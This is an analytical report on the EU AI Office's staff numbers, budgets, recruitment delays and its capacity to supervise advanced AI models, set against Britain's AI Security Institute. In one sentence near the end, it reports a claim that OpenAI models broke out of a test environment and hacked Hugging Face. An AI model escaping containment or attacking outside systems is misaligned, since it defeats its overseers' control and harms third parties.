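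The other 58 or so must have come by other routes. Some may have been new officials from the EU's general recruitment competitions, or experts on loan from national governments. But many were probably already in the Commission's digital department, since the founding decision provided for officials to move with their work. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 briefing from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes the Office as one of the few bodies in the network that grew out of an existing structure. The Office's six units include one for AI and robotics research and one for "AI for Societal Good", and the Commission was funding such work long before the AI Act.

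The transfers let officials who had drafted the Act start implementing it immediately, whereas a recruit from a technology company would first have had to learn how the Commission works. The transfers also explain how the Office could have 85 staff while, by Voss's count, only about 30 worked on the Act. A year earlier, the Commission had promised 80 additional people for that work. Voss suspected that it was counting staff across the whole Office towards the promise, including those who dealt with international coordination.

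The figure of 145 does not separate new employees from transferred ones, so it does not show how much capacity the EU has added since 2023. The 60 people added since December 2024 are more likely to be new hires than the original 85, because the main reorganisation was over by then, though some may have come from other Commission departments.

### The 53 posts in the Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The amendments would postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems and give the AI Office a large new area of work. The proposal came with an estimate of the staff the Office would need for that work.

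Until then, the Office's main supervisory task was to oversee general-purpose models. The amendment added AI systems, the products that companies build with models. The Office would supervise a system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It would also supervise systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, whoever made the model. National authorities would otherwise have overseen these systems.

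The financial statement in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists the tasks involved. Staff would examine documentation, training data and, where necessary, source code. They would supervise tests under real conditions, respond to serious incidents and complaints, and impose penalties. The Office would also become responsible for the independent assessments that some high-risk products need before they go on sale. The Commission could delegate these assessments to licensed testing bodies, which the product's provider would pay directly. By 2028, the Office would also set up an EU "regulatory sandbox", in which companies develop and test new systems under supervision.

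The Commission estimated that this work required 53 full-time equivalents, of which 15 would come from the Office's existing staff.

| Staff | Full-time equivalents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 5 | Redeployed |
| Contract agents with legal and procedural expertise | 5 | Redeployed |
| Contract agents for the sandbox | 3 | Redeployed |
| IT and administrative staff | 2 | Redeployed |
| Additional external staff | 38 | New |
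| Total | 53 | |

MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* presented all 53 as additional hires, which overstates the increase by 15. The mistake is easy to make because one of the statement's footnotes refers to "48 additional FTEs", made up of 43 contract agents and 5 experts seconded from national governments. This appears to combine the 38 new staff with 10 external staff whom the Office already employs and would redeploy. The figure of 38 is more reliable because the main text explains where each of the other 15 would come from, and a separate staffing table gives the same division.

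The redeployment is harder to justify than the new posts. The Commission wrote that the Office's staff were "fully allocated" to implementing the AI Act correctly and on time, yet it planned to move 15 of them, about a tenth of the Office at its July 2026 size, to other work. It expected some savings, for instance by adapting IT tools it was already developing for the Act. Evaluators who know a company's model should also need less time to assess a product built on it. These savings are plausible, but the Commission did not show that they would free 15 people.

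The financial statement also does not estimate how many AI systems the Office would have to supervise. It predicts a "significant increase" and lists the number of systems as one of the indicators for judging the reform later. Without an expected number of systems, or of cases per employee, an outsider cannot check whether 53 people would be enough.

The Commission had a reasonable case for moving the work to Brussels. Companies would deal with one regulator instead of several, and national authorities, some of which struggle to find AI specialists, could concentrate on other products. Public administrations across the EU might then need fewer people in total. But for the AI Office, the 38 posts come with at least as much new work. They should not be counted as a remedy for any shortage of staff to supervise models, although some recruits may do both jobs.

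The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026). Six days later, the Office began enforcing the Act's bans and transparency rules for the products now under its supervision (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It has more time to prepare for the more demanding rules on high-risk systems, which do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

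### Were the 38 people hired?

On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, the news agency AP reported that the EU was expanding the Office "with an additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies". Readers could easily take this to mean that the Commission had hired them and they were about to start.

These are almost certainly the 38 new posts from the Digital Omnibus. Soares reported a day earlier that the Commission had proposed 38 additional employees to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks", a phrase that appears word for word in the financial statement. She also said the allocation still depended on the EU's 2027 budget procedure. The Office's AI safety unit also had 38 people that month, but they are a separate group.

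The July call for applications confirms that the Commission had yet to fill the posts. In it, the European Commission (2026) estimated that about 40 contract-agent jobs would become available in the Office "over the year 2027". It sought technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act. It also reserved the right to adjust, postpone or stop the recruitment, depending on the outcome of several processes, including negotiations on the EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034. The call does not mention the figure of 38, but its timing, purpose and type of contract all match. "About 40" may be a rounded number or may include replacements for people who leave.

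*EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, an article in the Cypriot outlet Politis, was more careful than AP and described the jobs as advertised. It said they were expected to be in two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the safety of the most advanced models. The units then employed 71 people. Another 38 would bring them to 109, an increase of more than half but still far below the 200 that Voss wanted by the end of 2025. The whole Office would grow to 183 if nobody left.

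The recruits will arrive later than the Commission planned in its 2025 statement, which budgeted for the external staff to work for six months of 2026. Parliament and the member states did not reach a political agreement on the amendment until May 2026, and the Commission could hardly fill posts for tasks that were not yet law. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how efficiently the Office recruits. At the Office's average net growth since December 2024, adding 38 people would take about a year, so it could realistically fill the posts during 2027 if the money is available from January.

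### The source of the €46.5 million figure

A Transformer article comparing the AI Office with other safety institutes put its budget at €46.5 million, crediting the Centre for Future Generations. The Centre's 2024 briefing describes the amount as "setup funding" in one place and the Office's "initial budget" in another, with the money "reallocated from existing budgets". It cites no Commission document for the amount and doesn't specify the period or kinds of spending covered. The figure could have come from published material, which was the author's main source, or from interviews with staff at several institutes.

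There is good evidence that the Commission reallocated money, whatever the amount. The Commission told member states in early 2024 that it did not expect additional financing for the Office before the end of 2027. It would use money from the Digital Europe Programme, as the founding decision provided. That programme also supports cybersecurity and supercomputing projects. Later that year, according to the Council of the European Union, a draft amendment to the EU budget changed the remarks on the programme's support expenditure line because of the AI Office. Budget remarks describe what a line may pay for, so changing them can allow a new use of the money without increasing the total.

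The €46.5 million is unlikely to be an annual staff budget and probably covers several years or substantial spending besides salaries. The costs in the Digital Omnibus statement work out at about €101,000 a year for each external employee and €188,000 for each official. At those rates, the 145 staff of July 2026 would cost between €15 million and €27 million a year, depending on how many were officials, and the Office was much smaller in 2024.

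The Commission's original staffing plan points to several years. If all 80 recruits had been external staff and the 20 transfers officials, their annual cost would have been

80 × €101,000 + 20 × €188,000 = about €11.8 million.

At that rate, €46.5 million would last 3.9 years, almost exactly the time from the Office's creation in January 2024 to the end of the EU's long-term budget in December 2027. The match may be a coincidence, since the Commission could not have filled every post on the first day and the Office also has other expenses. But the €46.5 million more plausibly covers that whole period than a single year.

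Transformer's comparison with Britain is therefore unreliable. It said the British institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's funding. That sum was an initial investment, and the British government also promised to keep funding the institute at its 2024–25 level until 2030. If the AI Office's €46.5 million has to last four years, the difference is probably much larger than a factor of two. It could be smaller if the EU figure excludes the salaries of permanent officials, which come from a different part of the budget.

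### The EU budgets for 2026, 2027 and beyond

The AI Office is funded from several parts of the EU budget. The general administrative section pays for permanent officials, while the Digital Europe Programme's support and AI lines cover external staff and some operating costs. No single budget line shows the Office's total cost, so the best official figures are those for the new Digital Omnibus tasks.

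| Cost of the Digital Omnibus tasks (€ million) | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| External staff (48 full-time equivalents) | 2.429 | 4.858 |
| Officials (5 full-time equivalents) | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Other administrative costs | 0.238 | 1.450 |
| Operating costs | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Total | 4.107 | 7.748 |

Much of this spending is not new. The officials and 10 of the external staff already work for the Office, and the Commission had reserved the operating money before it proposed the amendment. At the average cost per person, the 38 new staff account for about €3.8 million of the €7.7 million in 2027.

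For 2026, the Commission planned to move €2.6 million within the administrative part of Digital Europe. The Omnibus staff were to be added to the staffing level agreed in that year's budget. The Commission did not expect the new contract agents until 2027, so it cannot have needed most of their share of the money in 2026.

For the 2027 budget, the Commission intended to request the transfer of about €6.3 million from Digital Europe's AI line to the programme's support line, so that money for AI projects would instead pay for salaries and other administrative costs. It argued that the change contributes to the programme's aim of speeding up the development and use of AI in Europe. Companies that hoped for project grants may disagree, but the alternatives were to take the money from another programme or ask member states for more. The Commission called for applications in July, before it knew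 whether it would have the money to pay new staff, because the Parliament and the member states normally settle the EU budget in the last weeks of the preceding year.

Funding after 2027 is less certain. The current Digital Europe Programme ends with the 2021–2027 long-term budget, so the Office's contract staff will need another source of money from January 2028, at about the time the first high-risk rules begin to apply. In its statement, the Commission describes the new tasks as permanent and estimates their cost "after 2027" at €8.2 million, apparently per year. The negotiations on the 2028–2034 budget could confirm or reduce this planning figure.

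## How many people supervise the most advanced models in the EU

At the end of July 2026, days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, 38 of its 145 staff worked in the AI safety unit, which oversees the most advanced general-purpose models. Other counts from that summer range from about 35 to "over 40". Critics want roughly four times as many people by 2030. The Commission says it has the tools it needs and can call on outside experts.

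### The counts from June to September 2026

The highest figure is "over 40" people in the AI safety unit, which Henna Virkkunen gave in the same parliamentary reply as the Office's total staff. Pisonero Hernández quotes the reply, which answered a question from Piotr Müller. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Müller had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on them.

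Lower figures appeared within weeks. On 28 July, Stan (2026) reported a team of 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares that the unit had 38 people. At the start of August, the Croatian news site tportal relayed a Politico figure of 37 officials in *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

The figure of about 35 comes from Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger enforcement. She told Soares that "only about 35 people work on enforcement". In August, the Swedish business site Dagens PS repeated the number as an estimate of the staff who supervise the most powerful models (*EU blir världens AI-polis*). It credited a researcher called Théophile Touzet, probably the same person under the wrong first name. The New York Times reported on 27 September that the unit had about 40 people,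 according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Figure | Reported by | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Over 40 | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández | Everyone in the unit |
| 28 July | 36 | Stan | The unit, perhaps on an earlier date |
| 30 July | 38 | Commission official, in Soares | Everyone in the unit |
| 30 July | About 35 | Touzet, in Soares | People working on enforcement |
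| About 1 August | 37 | tportal, from Politico | Officials in the unit |
| 27 September | About 40 | New York Times, in Uuk | The unit, rounded |

The reported figure went from 36 to 38 to 37 in five days, which hiring cannot explain. The reporters probably used lists from slightly different dates or counted different categories of staff. A Commission unit can include permanent officials, contract agents, experts on loan from national governments and trainees, and leaving out one or two of these groups would explain the whole difference. Virkkunen's higher number may include groups the reporters left out, or a few people may have left between June and late July.

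The best figure for the start of enforcement is 38. A Commission official gave it together with a figure for a neighbouring unit, so it probably comes from a staff list. The September figure of "about 40" is consistent with 38 and isn't evidence of growth. The choice of figure matters little for the argument about understaffing, because 160 people would be about four times any of these figures.

More importantly, the safety unit does not enforce the rules alone. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, the Commission set up the Office so that the safety unit identifies systemic risks, possible ways to reduce them, and methods of testing, while the regulation and compliance unit contributes to investigations of possible infringements and administers sanctions. If OpenAI refused to hand over a document, engineers in the safety unit might notice what was missing, but lawyers in the compliance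 unit would probably have to build much of the case.

The compliance unit had 34 people in July, so the two units together had 72, about half of the Office. The compliance unit also works with member states on the rest of the AI Act, so not all 72 supervise advanced models. The number of people who could work on a case against a model developer is therefore between 38 and 72. Touzet's "about 35" might refer to the compliance unit, since it is closer to that unit's 34 staff than to the safety unit's 38, although her concern with the most capable models makes this less likely.

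### Who works in the unit

Virkkunen wrote that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. With a staff of 38, that means at least 20 people, and possibly many more. Some of them may not test models, because someone with a computer science degree may instead negotiate with companies or draft guidance.

The Commission does not publish the names of junior officials, but a few members of the unit are known. Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND, was its first employee, according to Transformer. Friederike Grosse-Holz came from Britain's AI Security Institute. Simon Möller, who leads on AI safety, had worked for Google in Zürich. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor in 2023, joined the Commission early in 2025 but has since left. They have the kind of experience a supervisor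 of advanced models needs, but they are among the best-known hires, so they are weak evidence about the experience of the other thirty or so.

The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole Office, managed it in the meantime. The Commission then chose Matthieu Delescluse, Bertuzzi reported in December 2025 (*Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and two decades of experience in digital policy, including telecoms regulation and mobile roaming prices, but no direct experience in AI safety. That background is reasonable for someone who has to take a case through the Commission, provided he has senior scientists to rely on. The Office still lacked a lead scientific adviser when he was appointed.

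### Estimates of the staff needed

Axel Voss made the earliest well-known demand in December 2024, when he called for the safety and compliance units to have over 200 people between them by the end of 2025. He argued that supervisors needed expertise in every systemic risk, in market developments and in law, and had to keep up with the technology. But he took the number from Virkkunen's promise of 200 people by the same date for the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and asked for the same ambition on AI.

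The analogy is fair as a statement about political priorities but a poor way to calculate staffing needs, because the two laws differ in the number of companies, the kind of evidence and the amount of technical testing. Christoph also points out that the team for the platform law started with people who had years of experience in EU competition cases. A less experienced team might need more people for the same work or take longer to do it.

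Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, who chaired work on the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for model developers, reportedly called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for implementation overall. The source is GPAI Oversight, an unofficial website that also lists the unit head's post as vacant in March 2026, three months after Delescluse's appointment was reported. The figure of 200 matches Voss's, and the figure of 100 would be the clearest target for the safety unit alone, but both need confirmation from a better source.

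Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank, judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports this conclusion but not the workload behind it, such as the number of models, the depth of testing or the cost. He adds that the new tasks in the Digital Omnibus make the shortage worse.

The same number appears in an open letter from eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts, who asked the Commission to increase the team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech site for entrepreneurs. Dagens PS wrote that over 150 people would probably be needed. This estimate comes directly after a citation of Touzet, so it may be hers too.

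| Estimate | Staff | Work covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss | Over 200 | Safety and compliance units | End of 2025 |
| Bengio and Schaake, in GPAI Oversight | 100 | Safety unit | None given |
| Bengio and Schaake, in GPAI Oversight | 200 | All implementation | None given |
| Pour Demain, in Christoph | At least 160 | Supervision of general-purpose models | 2030 |
| Eight think tanks, in AI Founders | 160 | Enforcement | 2030 |
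| Touzet (probably), in Dagens PS | Over 150 | The most powerful models | None given |

The last three rows should probably count as one estimate. The think tanks' number and date are identical to Pour Demain's, and organisations that campaign on the same issue read each other's reports. SaferAI also helped organise a July letter urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve", which may be the same letter. The agreement among these sources therefore adds little evidence that their shared target is right.

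National authorities supervise most AI products used in healthcare or recruitment, and the safety unit's staff deal with far fewer companies. AI Founders also exaggerates what the 36 people have to do. It describes them as responsible for regulating AI across the whole EU and concludes that a Czech company using AI in those fields has little to fear except a complaint.

### What 160 people would do and cost

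How many staff the Office needs depends above all on whether it checks developers' test results on paper, which takes few people, or repeats some of the tests, which takes many. The AI Act puts the first duty on the companies. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

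Suppose that ten developers each release three important models a year, which makes 30 models. If four people spend a month reading the documents for each one and questioning the developer, the work comes to

30 × 4 × 1 = 120 months, or 10 full-time equivalents.

Now suppose that the Office also tests every model for the four systemic risks on which the Commission has concentrated: help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and mass manipulation. With three specialists per risk working for two months on each model, testing alone comes to

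30 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 720 months, or 60 full-time equivalents.

These inputs are invented, and real ones could easily be half or double. On these assumptions, 38 people are enough to review the documents of every major developer and test a few models in depth, but far too few to test them all, investigate several companies at once and develop new methods. A defender of the Commission and a critic can therefore both be right about the 38, depending on what they expect the Office to do. Someone who expects it to do all of this could easily arrive at 160.

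In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If the safety unit did nothing else, it would have little more than one person per company, while a team of 160 would have about five. These averages are only a rough guide, because some companies matter more than others. Touzet advised concentrating the staff on the few providers with the most capable models.

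Money is a smaller obstacle than the number of staff suggests. At the rates in the Commission's financial statement for the Digital Omnibus, 160 people would cost €16 million a year if all were contract agents and €30 million if all were officials. The 124 additional people would account for €12.5 million to €23 million of that. These figures exclude computing power and outside testers, which could be expensive. By Christoph's calculation, a fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Office could not spend a fine on salaries, but the comparison shows how little supervision costs relative to the turnover of the firms it covers.

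### Could the unit reach 160 by 2030?

From mid-2026 to the end of 2030 is four and a half years. Going from 36 people to 160 in that time would require

(160 − 36) ÷ 4.5 = about 28 net hires a year.

The whole AI Office grew by about 60 people from December 2024 to August 2026, or about 36 a year. The safety unit would therefore need more than three-quarters of that annual growth, which all six units shared, every year until 2030.

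The unit would also need to replace staff who leave. If a tenth left each year, it would lose about ten people a year on average as it grew, and would have to hire 38 a year rather than 28. Turnover is likely to be at least that high, because the regulator's best engineers can move to an AI company or to London.

The target of 160 looks easier to reach if it covers both units. Pour Demain's recommendation concerns the capacity to supervise general-purpose models, which could reasonably include the lawyers in the compliance unit. Starting from the two units' 72 people, the Commission would need just under 20 net hires a year. Voss counted about 30 people working on the AI Act in December 2024. If they were the equivalent of the two units, staffing has since grown by 42, or about 25 a year, which is already fast enough. The comparison is imperfect because some of the 72 have other duties. Still,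 whether hiring would have to accelerate steeply or not at all depends on who counts towards the 160, and anyone who uses that number as a target should specify this.

The 38 posts that the Commission plans to fill in 2027 would help, but they come with new duties and would be shared by both units. If the safety unit got half of them, it would have 57 people at the end of 2027 and would then need to add 34 a year to reach 160 on its own. No approved budget covers those later posts.

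Voss's timetable was unrealistic. To go from 30 people to 200 during 2025, the Commission would have had to add staff almost five times as fast as the Office actually grew. He may have meant the target to start a negotiation.

### The comparison with Britain

Critics often compare the AI Office with Britain's AI Security Institute, which had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff, though the institute has no law to enforce. Transformer quoted Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, as saying he found it hard to understand why the EU was "much less ambitious".

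The size of the gap depends on what one compares.

| Britain, August 2025 | EU, July 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 250, whole institute | 145, whole AI Office | 1.7 |
| 250, whole institute | 72, safety and compliance units | 3.5 |
| 250, whole institute | 38, safety unit | 6.6 |
| 90 technical staff | 20 to 38 technical staff in the safety unit | 2.4 to 4.5 |

The first ratio overstates the EU's supervisory capacity, because the AI Office also promotes robotics and supports startups. The third understates it, because the British total includes managers, policy staff and administrators, while some of their equivalents in Brussels work outside the safety unit. Technical staff are the closest match. Britain had at least twice as many of them a year earlier, and perhaps more than four times as many. In 2024 Voss compared the whole British institute, then more than 150 people, with the 30 or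 so people implementing the AI Act in Brussels, and concluded that Britain had five times the EU's capacity. His comparison is closest to the ratio that counts the safety and compliance units together.

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that the EU AI Office and the British institute had overlapping mandates and several functions in common. It considered where they should collaborate, coordinate, only keep each other informed or work separately. If the British institute shares a test for dangerous biological knowledge, the EU needs fewer people to develop one.

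The comparison is less damning than it seems because Britain has no comparable law. Britain's institute studies new risks and develops tests for them, research that could employ almost any number of scientists. The EU can require developers to run tests at their own expense and hand over the results. According to tportal, Delescluse told a London event held by the research non-profit FAR.AI that the Commission had ways to make companies use the most advanced methods to evaluate their models.

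Enforcement also creates work that Britain avoids. A research institute can publish a tentative finding, but the Commission has to support its decisions with evidence that would hold up in court, treat companies consistently and examine the arguments of those that disagree. Having powers to compel may therefore mean that the EU needs fewer engineers but more lawyers, and the net effect on staff could go either way. Britain has shown that a European government can assemble about 90 technical specialists in AI safety within two years. That weakens any claim that the EU's unit is small because such people cannot be found, though Britain can recruit from more countries and pay more flexibly.

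### What the Commission answers

In her answer to Müller, Virkkunen pointed to help from outside the unit. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission's digital department and its separate cybersecurity unit. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, so the agency may learn things about an advanced model that the AI Office can use. This helps with cybersecurity, but it does not add anyone who can assess manipulation or loss of control. Virkkunen also pointed to the powers the Office would gain in August, which should save staff the time they had spent on persuasion.

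In October she said that the EU had sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. She defended the AI Act, saying it covers a model's whole life cycle, and cited the recommendations of a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab 48. The panel's members would more than double the unit if they worked full time, but they are independent experts, not employees. If each gave the EU ten days a year, the total would be 600 days, or fewer than three full-time equivalents. They are useful mainly for their rare expertise, such as judging whether a biology test is meaningful. Christoph warns that even fewer independent people are qualified to assess frontier models than work in the unit.

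Workers at AI companies can also report illegal conduct to the Commission through a confidential channel, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. A good tip could save the Office months of testing, but its staff still have to read and check each report.

These answers cover the Commission's powers better than its staffing. A legal right to inspect source code is of little use without someone free to read it, and by requesting 38 more posts, the Commission admitted that its existing staff could not take on everything. But more staff would not fix every weakness that critics mention. The New York Times reported that when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the case fell into a legal grey area because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Uuk writes that Voss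 told a Politico podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, but also blamed the Commission's working methods.

Because the unit has so few specialists, the immediate dispute is over what they should work on. Touzet suggested cyber risks as a possible starting point, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission must resist putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control because they make headlines. If the unit had only the minimum of 20 technical staff and split them equally among the four risks, each would have five people. Many of the staff are cybersecurity specialists, so some of the other risks probably have fewer.

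## Why the AI Office recruits slowly

The AI safety unit has so few specialists partly because the Commission takes months to hire each one. The AI Office's post of head of AI safety was empty for about 18 months, and its post of lead scientific adviser for about 25. Until mid-2026 the Commission had planned more jobs than it filled, so a lack of posts was not the main limit on the Office's growth. The next round of hiring, in 2027, also depends on the EU budget.

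### From vacancy notice to first day

A technology specialist usually joins the Office as a contract agent. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the July call for about 40 such staff, explains the procedure. Candidates had to fill in a form by 8 September and register with EPSO, the EU's recruitment office. When a job becomes vacant, the Commission searches the forms for the best matches and may invite them to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test is compulsory but does not guarantee a job. The jobs become available during 2027, so successful applicants will wait about four to sixteen months after the deadline.

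The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years in total. A specialist who started in late 2024 must leave by late 2030 unless they get another type of post. Campaigners want the EU to have 160 people supervising advanced models by 2030, so the Commission may have to replace its earliest recruits just as it tries to reach that number.

The Commission can hire temporary agents for senior jobs at the AI Office, but only after considering insiders. In May 2025 the European Commission (2025) advertised for a team leader in the regulation and compliance unit. It could hire an outsider only if it found no suitable candidate among officials of the EU institutions and people who had passed an EU recruitment competition. An outsider would get a contract of one to three years, which the Commission could extend once by up to two years.

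Under both notices, applicants must be EU citizens, provide character references, have completed any compulsory military service, and have a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. Neither notice lists a security clearance as a condition, though the 2026 jobs are subject to rules on conflicts of interest. The team leader must also pass a medical check before starting and complete nine months of probation.

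The notices do not state how long selection normally takes. Transformer put it at several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The Office's own calls suggest this estimate is about right. Applications for its first technology specialists closed on 27 March 2024, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, and a second round followed in July. When the European Commission advertised for legal and policy officers that December, it described earlier recruits as still "undergoing recruitment". If those recruits included people from the July round, some specialists had been waiting about five months.

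### How far the pay falls short

In autumn 2025 Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's recent job postings. EU staff pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, so they take home more than they would from the same gross salary elsewhere. Some also receive allowances for living abroad or having a family. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but could not compete with AI experts' salaries.

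The technology specialists in the 2026 call belong to function group IV, the highest grade group for contract agents. The financial statement for the Digital Omnibus budgets about €101,000 a year for each external employee, or about $120,000 at Transformer's exchange rate. An employer's costs normally exceed the salary, so $120,000 is a generous estimate of a specialist's pay. According to Transformer, technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures, which means at least $1 million and more than eight times as much. Even if the company employee paid half of that in tax and the EU specialist paid none, the ratio would be

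($1,000,000 × 0.5) ÷ $120,000 = about 4.2.

The Office therefore has little chance of outbidding a leading AI company for someone who mainly wants money, but many people who can evaluate models work at universities and non-profits, where pay is much lower. Transformer called the Office's salaries decent by academic standards. Jan Brauner came from the academic and non-profit sector. Simon Möller came from Google, so the pay does not rule out recruits from industry.

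The Commission has some discretion over the pay of temporary agents. They start at AD5, the lowest administrator grade, unless a recruitment competition in the field sets another grade. The Commission can offer AD6 or AD7 because of a candidate's experience or labour market conditions, and AD8 in "very exceptional circumstances". The team leader notice gives a range up to AD12, but the higher grades are presumably for existing officials. The post also calls for at least five years' experience in several areas of law and policy. An outsider with that experience could be several grades below an official doing the same job.

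### Citizenship, nationality and Brussels

The citizenship rule excludes British, American and Indian researchers unless they also hold an EU passport, even if they already work in Paris or Amsterdam. Britain's AI Security Institute advertises that it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent would be very small even if the Office could hire more people.

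Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reports that EU institutions may employ people from other countries under certain conditions if the service needs them, although Transformer described EU citizenship as compulsory for all Commission staff. Using this exception can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as chief economist, a role that has a say in penalties for large technology companies. She withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from French President Emmanuel Macron. An American who investigated OpenAI for the EU could face similar objections, and the Commission said it would prefer a European as its scientific adviser.

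The evidence is weaker that the Commission's wish to balance nationalities slows hiring. In its 2025 notice, the Commission encouraged applications from citizens of the 15 member states, out of 27, that had too few nationals among its staff. But it promised to recruit on merit and reserved no posts for any nationality. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that there was a fixed requirement and suspected an unspoken political preference. Such a preference could delay a decision between two good candidates. But the 15 countries include Germany and the Netherlands, so favouring their citizens would not necessarily mean hiring weaker specialists.

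All the jobs in both notices are in Brussels, though the 2025 notice offers some teleworking. Pal noted that sought-after European experts often move to the United States or choose London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam or Barcelona. Having to move for a contract that guarantees only one year may deter a researcher with a permanent job and a family in Barcelona more than the salary does.

### The two vacant leadership posts

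When the Office's new structure took effect in June 2024, every unit except AI safety had a head, and the post of lead scientific adviser was also vacant. The Commission did not expect to announce either appointment until that summer, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a French report that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, would head the safety unit. The job went instead to Matthieu Delescluse. Bertuzzi reported his appointment on 19 December 2025, 18 months after the new structure took effect, while tportal, citing Politico, dates it to January 2026.

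The search for the lead scientific adviser took longer and is better documented. MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* that the Commission first looked for someone already working in the EU institutions. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel argued that the Commission was very unlikely to find a qualified AI scientist there. They noted that the British and American institutes had hired former DeepMind and OpenAI researchers early on, and warned that without a respected scientist at the top, the Office would struggle to attract others.

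They were right about the internal search. It found nobody suitable, so the Commission opened the post to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*. The Commission took applications in November and December 2024. By May 2025 it had received dozens but appointed nobody, an official told Kroet. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, the Commission said it had appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford (The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). The announcement came more than 25 months after the Office's structure took effect and about 19 months after applications closed.

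A shortage of applicants cannot explain all of that delay, because the Commission lost around five months before it invited outsiders to apply. Perhaps none of the dozens who then applied was good enough, or the best ones refused the salary. During the rest of the search, the Office had to help write the code of practice for model developers without the person who was supposed to lead its scientific work.

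Abate is a professor of verification and control who studies how to establish that systems whose behaviour is partly random, such as autonomous vehicles, will stay within set limits. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he will support the Office's scientific assessment of general-purpose models. His background suits the job, since an evaluator has to predict a model's behaviour from a limited number of tests. Oxford still describes him as a professor in its computer science department, so he may be doing both jobs.

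### Known departures

At least two people left the AI Office for Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025. Wout Schellaert has also left, after at most about a year and a half; he confirmed his recent departure to Politico in the summer of 2026. Bertuzzi mentioned another departure in December 2025 that was expected to lead to further changes in the Office's leadership.

These departures are a small share of 145 staff and do not suggest an exodus, but junior officials can leave without press coverage. The AI Office also gained Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. Losing even one evaluator matters in such a small unit, especially if a replacement takes half a year to arrive.

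### Too few posts or too few recruits

The evidence suggests that the AI Office has been short of staff for different reasons at different times. An office can be short of staff because its budget allows too few posts or because it cannot fill the posts it has, and more money does not necessarily solve the second problem.

| Date | Evidence | Main limit on staff |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The Office planned for 140 staff, with some 80 still to recruit | Filling posts in a new office |
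| May 2025 | It had about 100 staff and planned for 140 by December; the adviser's post was still empty | Filling posts |
| Autumn 2025 | It had over 125 staff and wanted 35 more; both leadership posts were empty | Filling posts |
| July 2026 | It had 145 staff, fewer than planned for 2025; 38 new posts awaited a budget | Both |
| 2027 | About 40 jobs depend on the budget | Money first, then recruitment |

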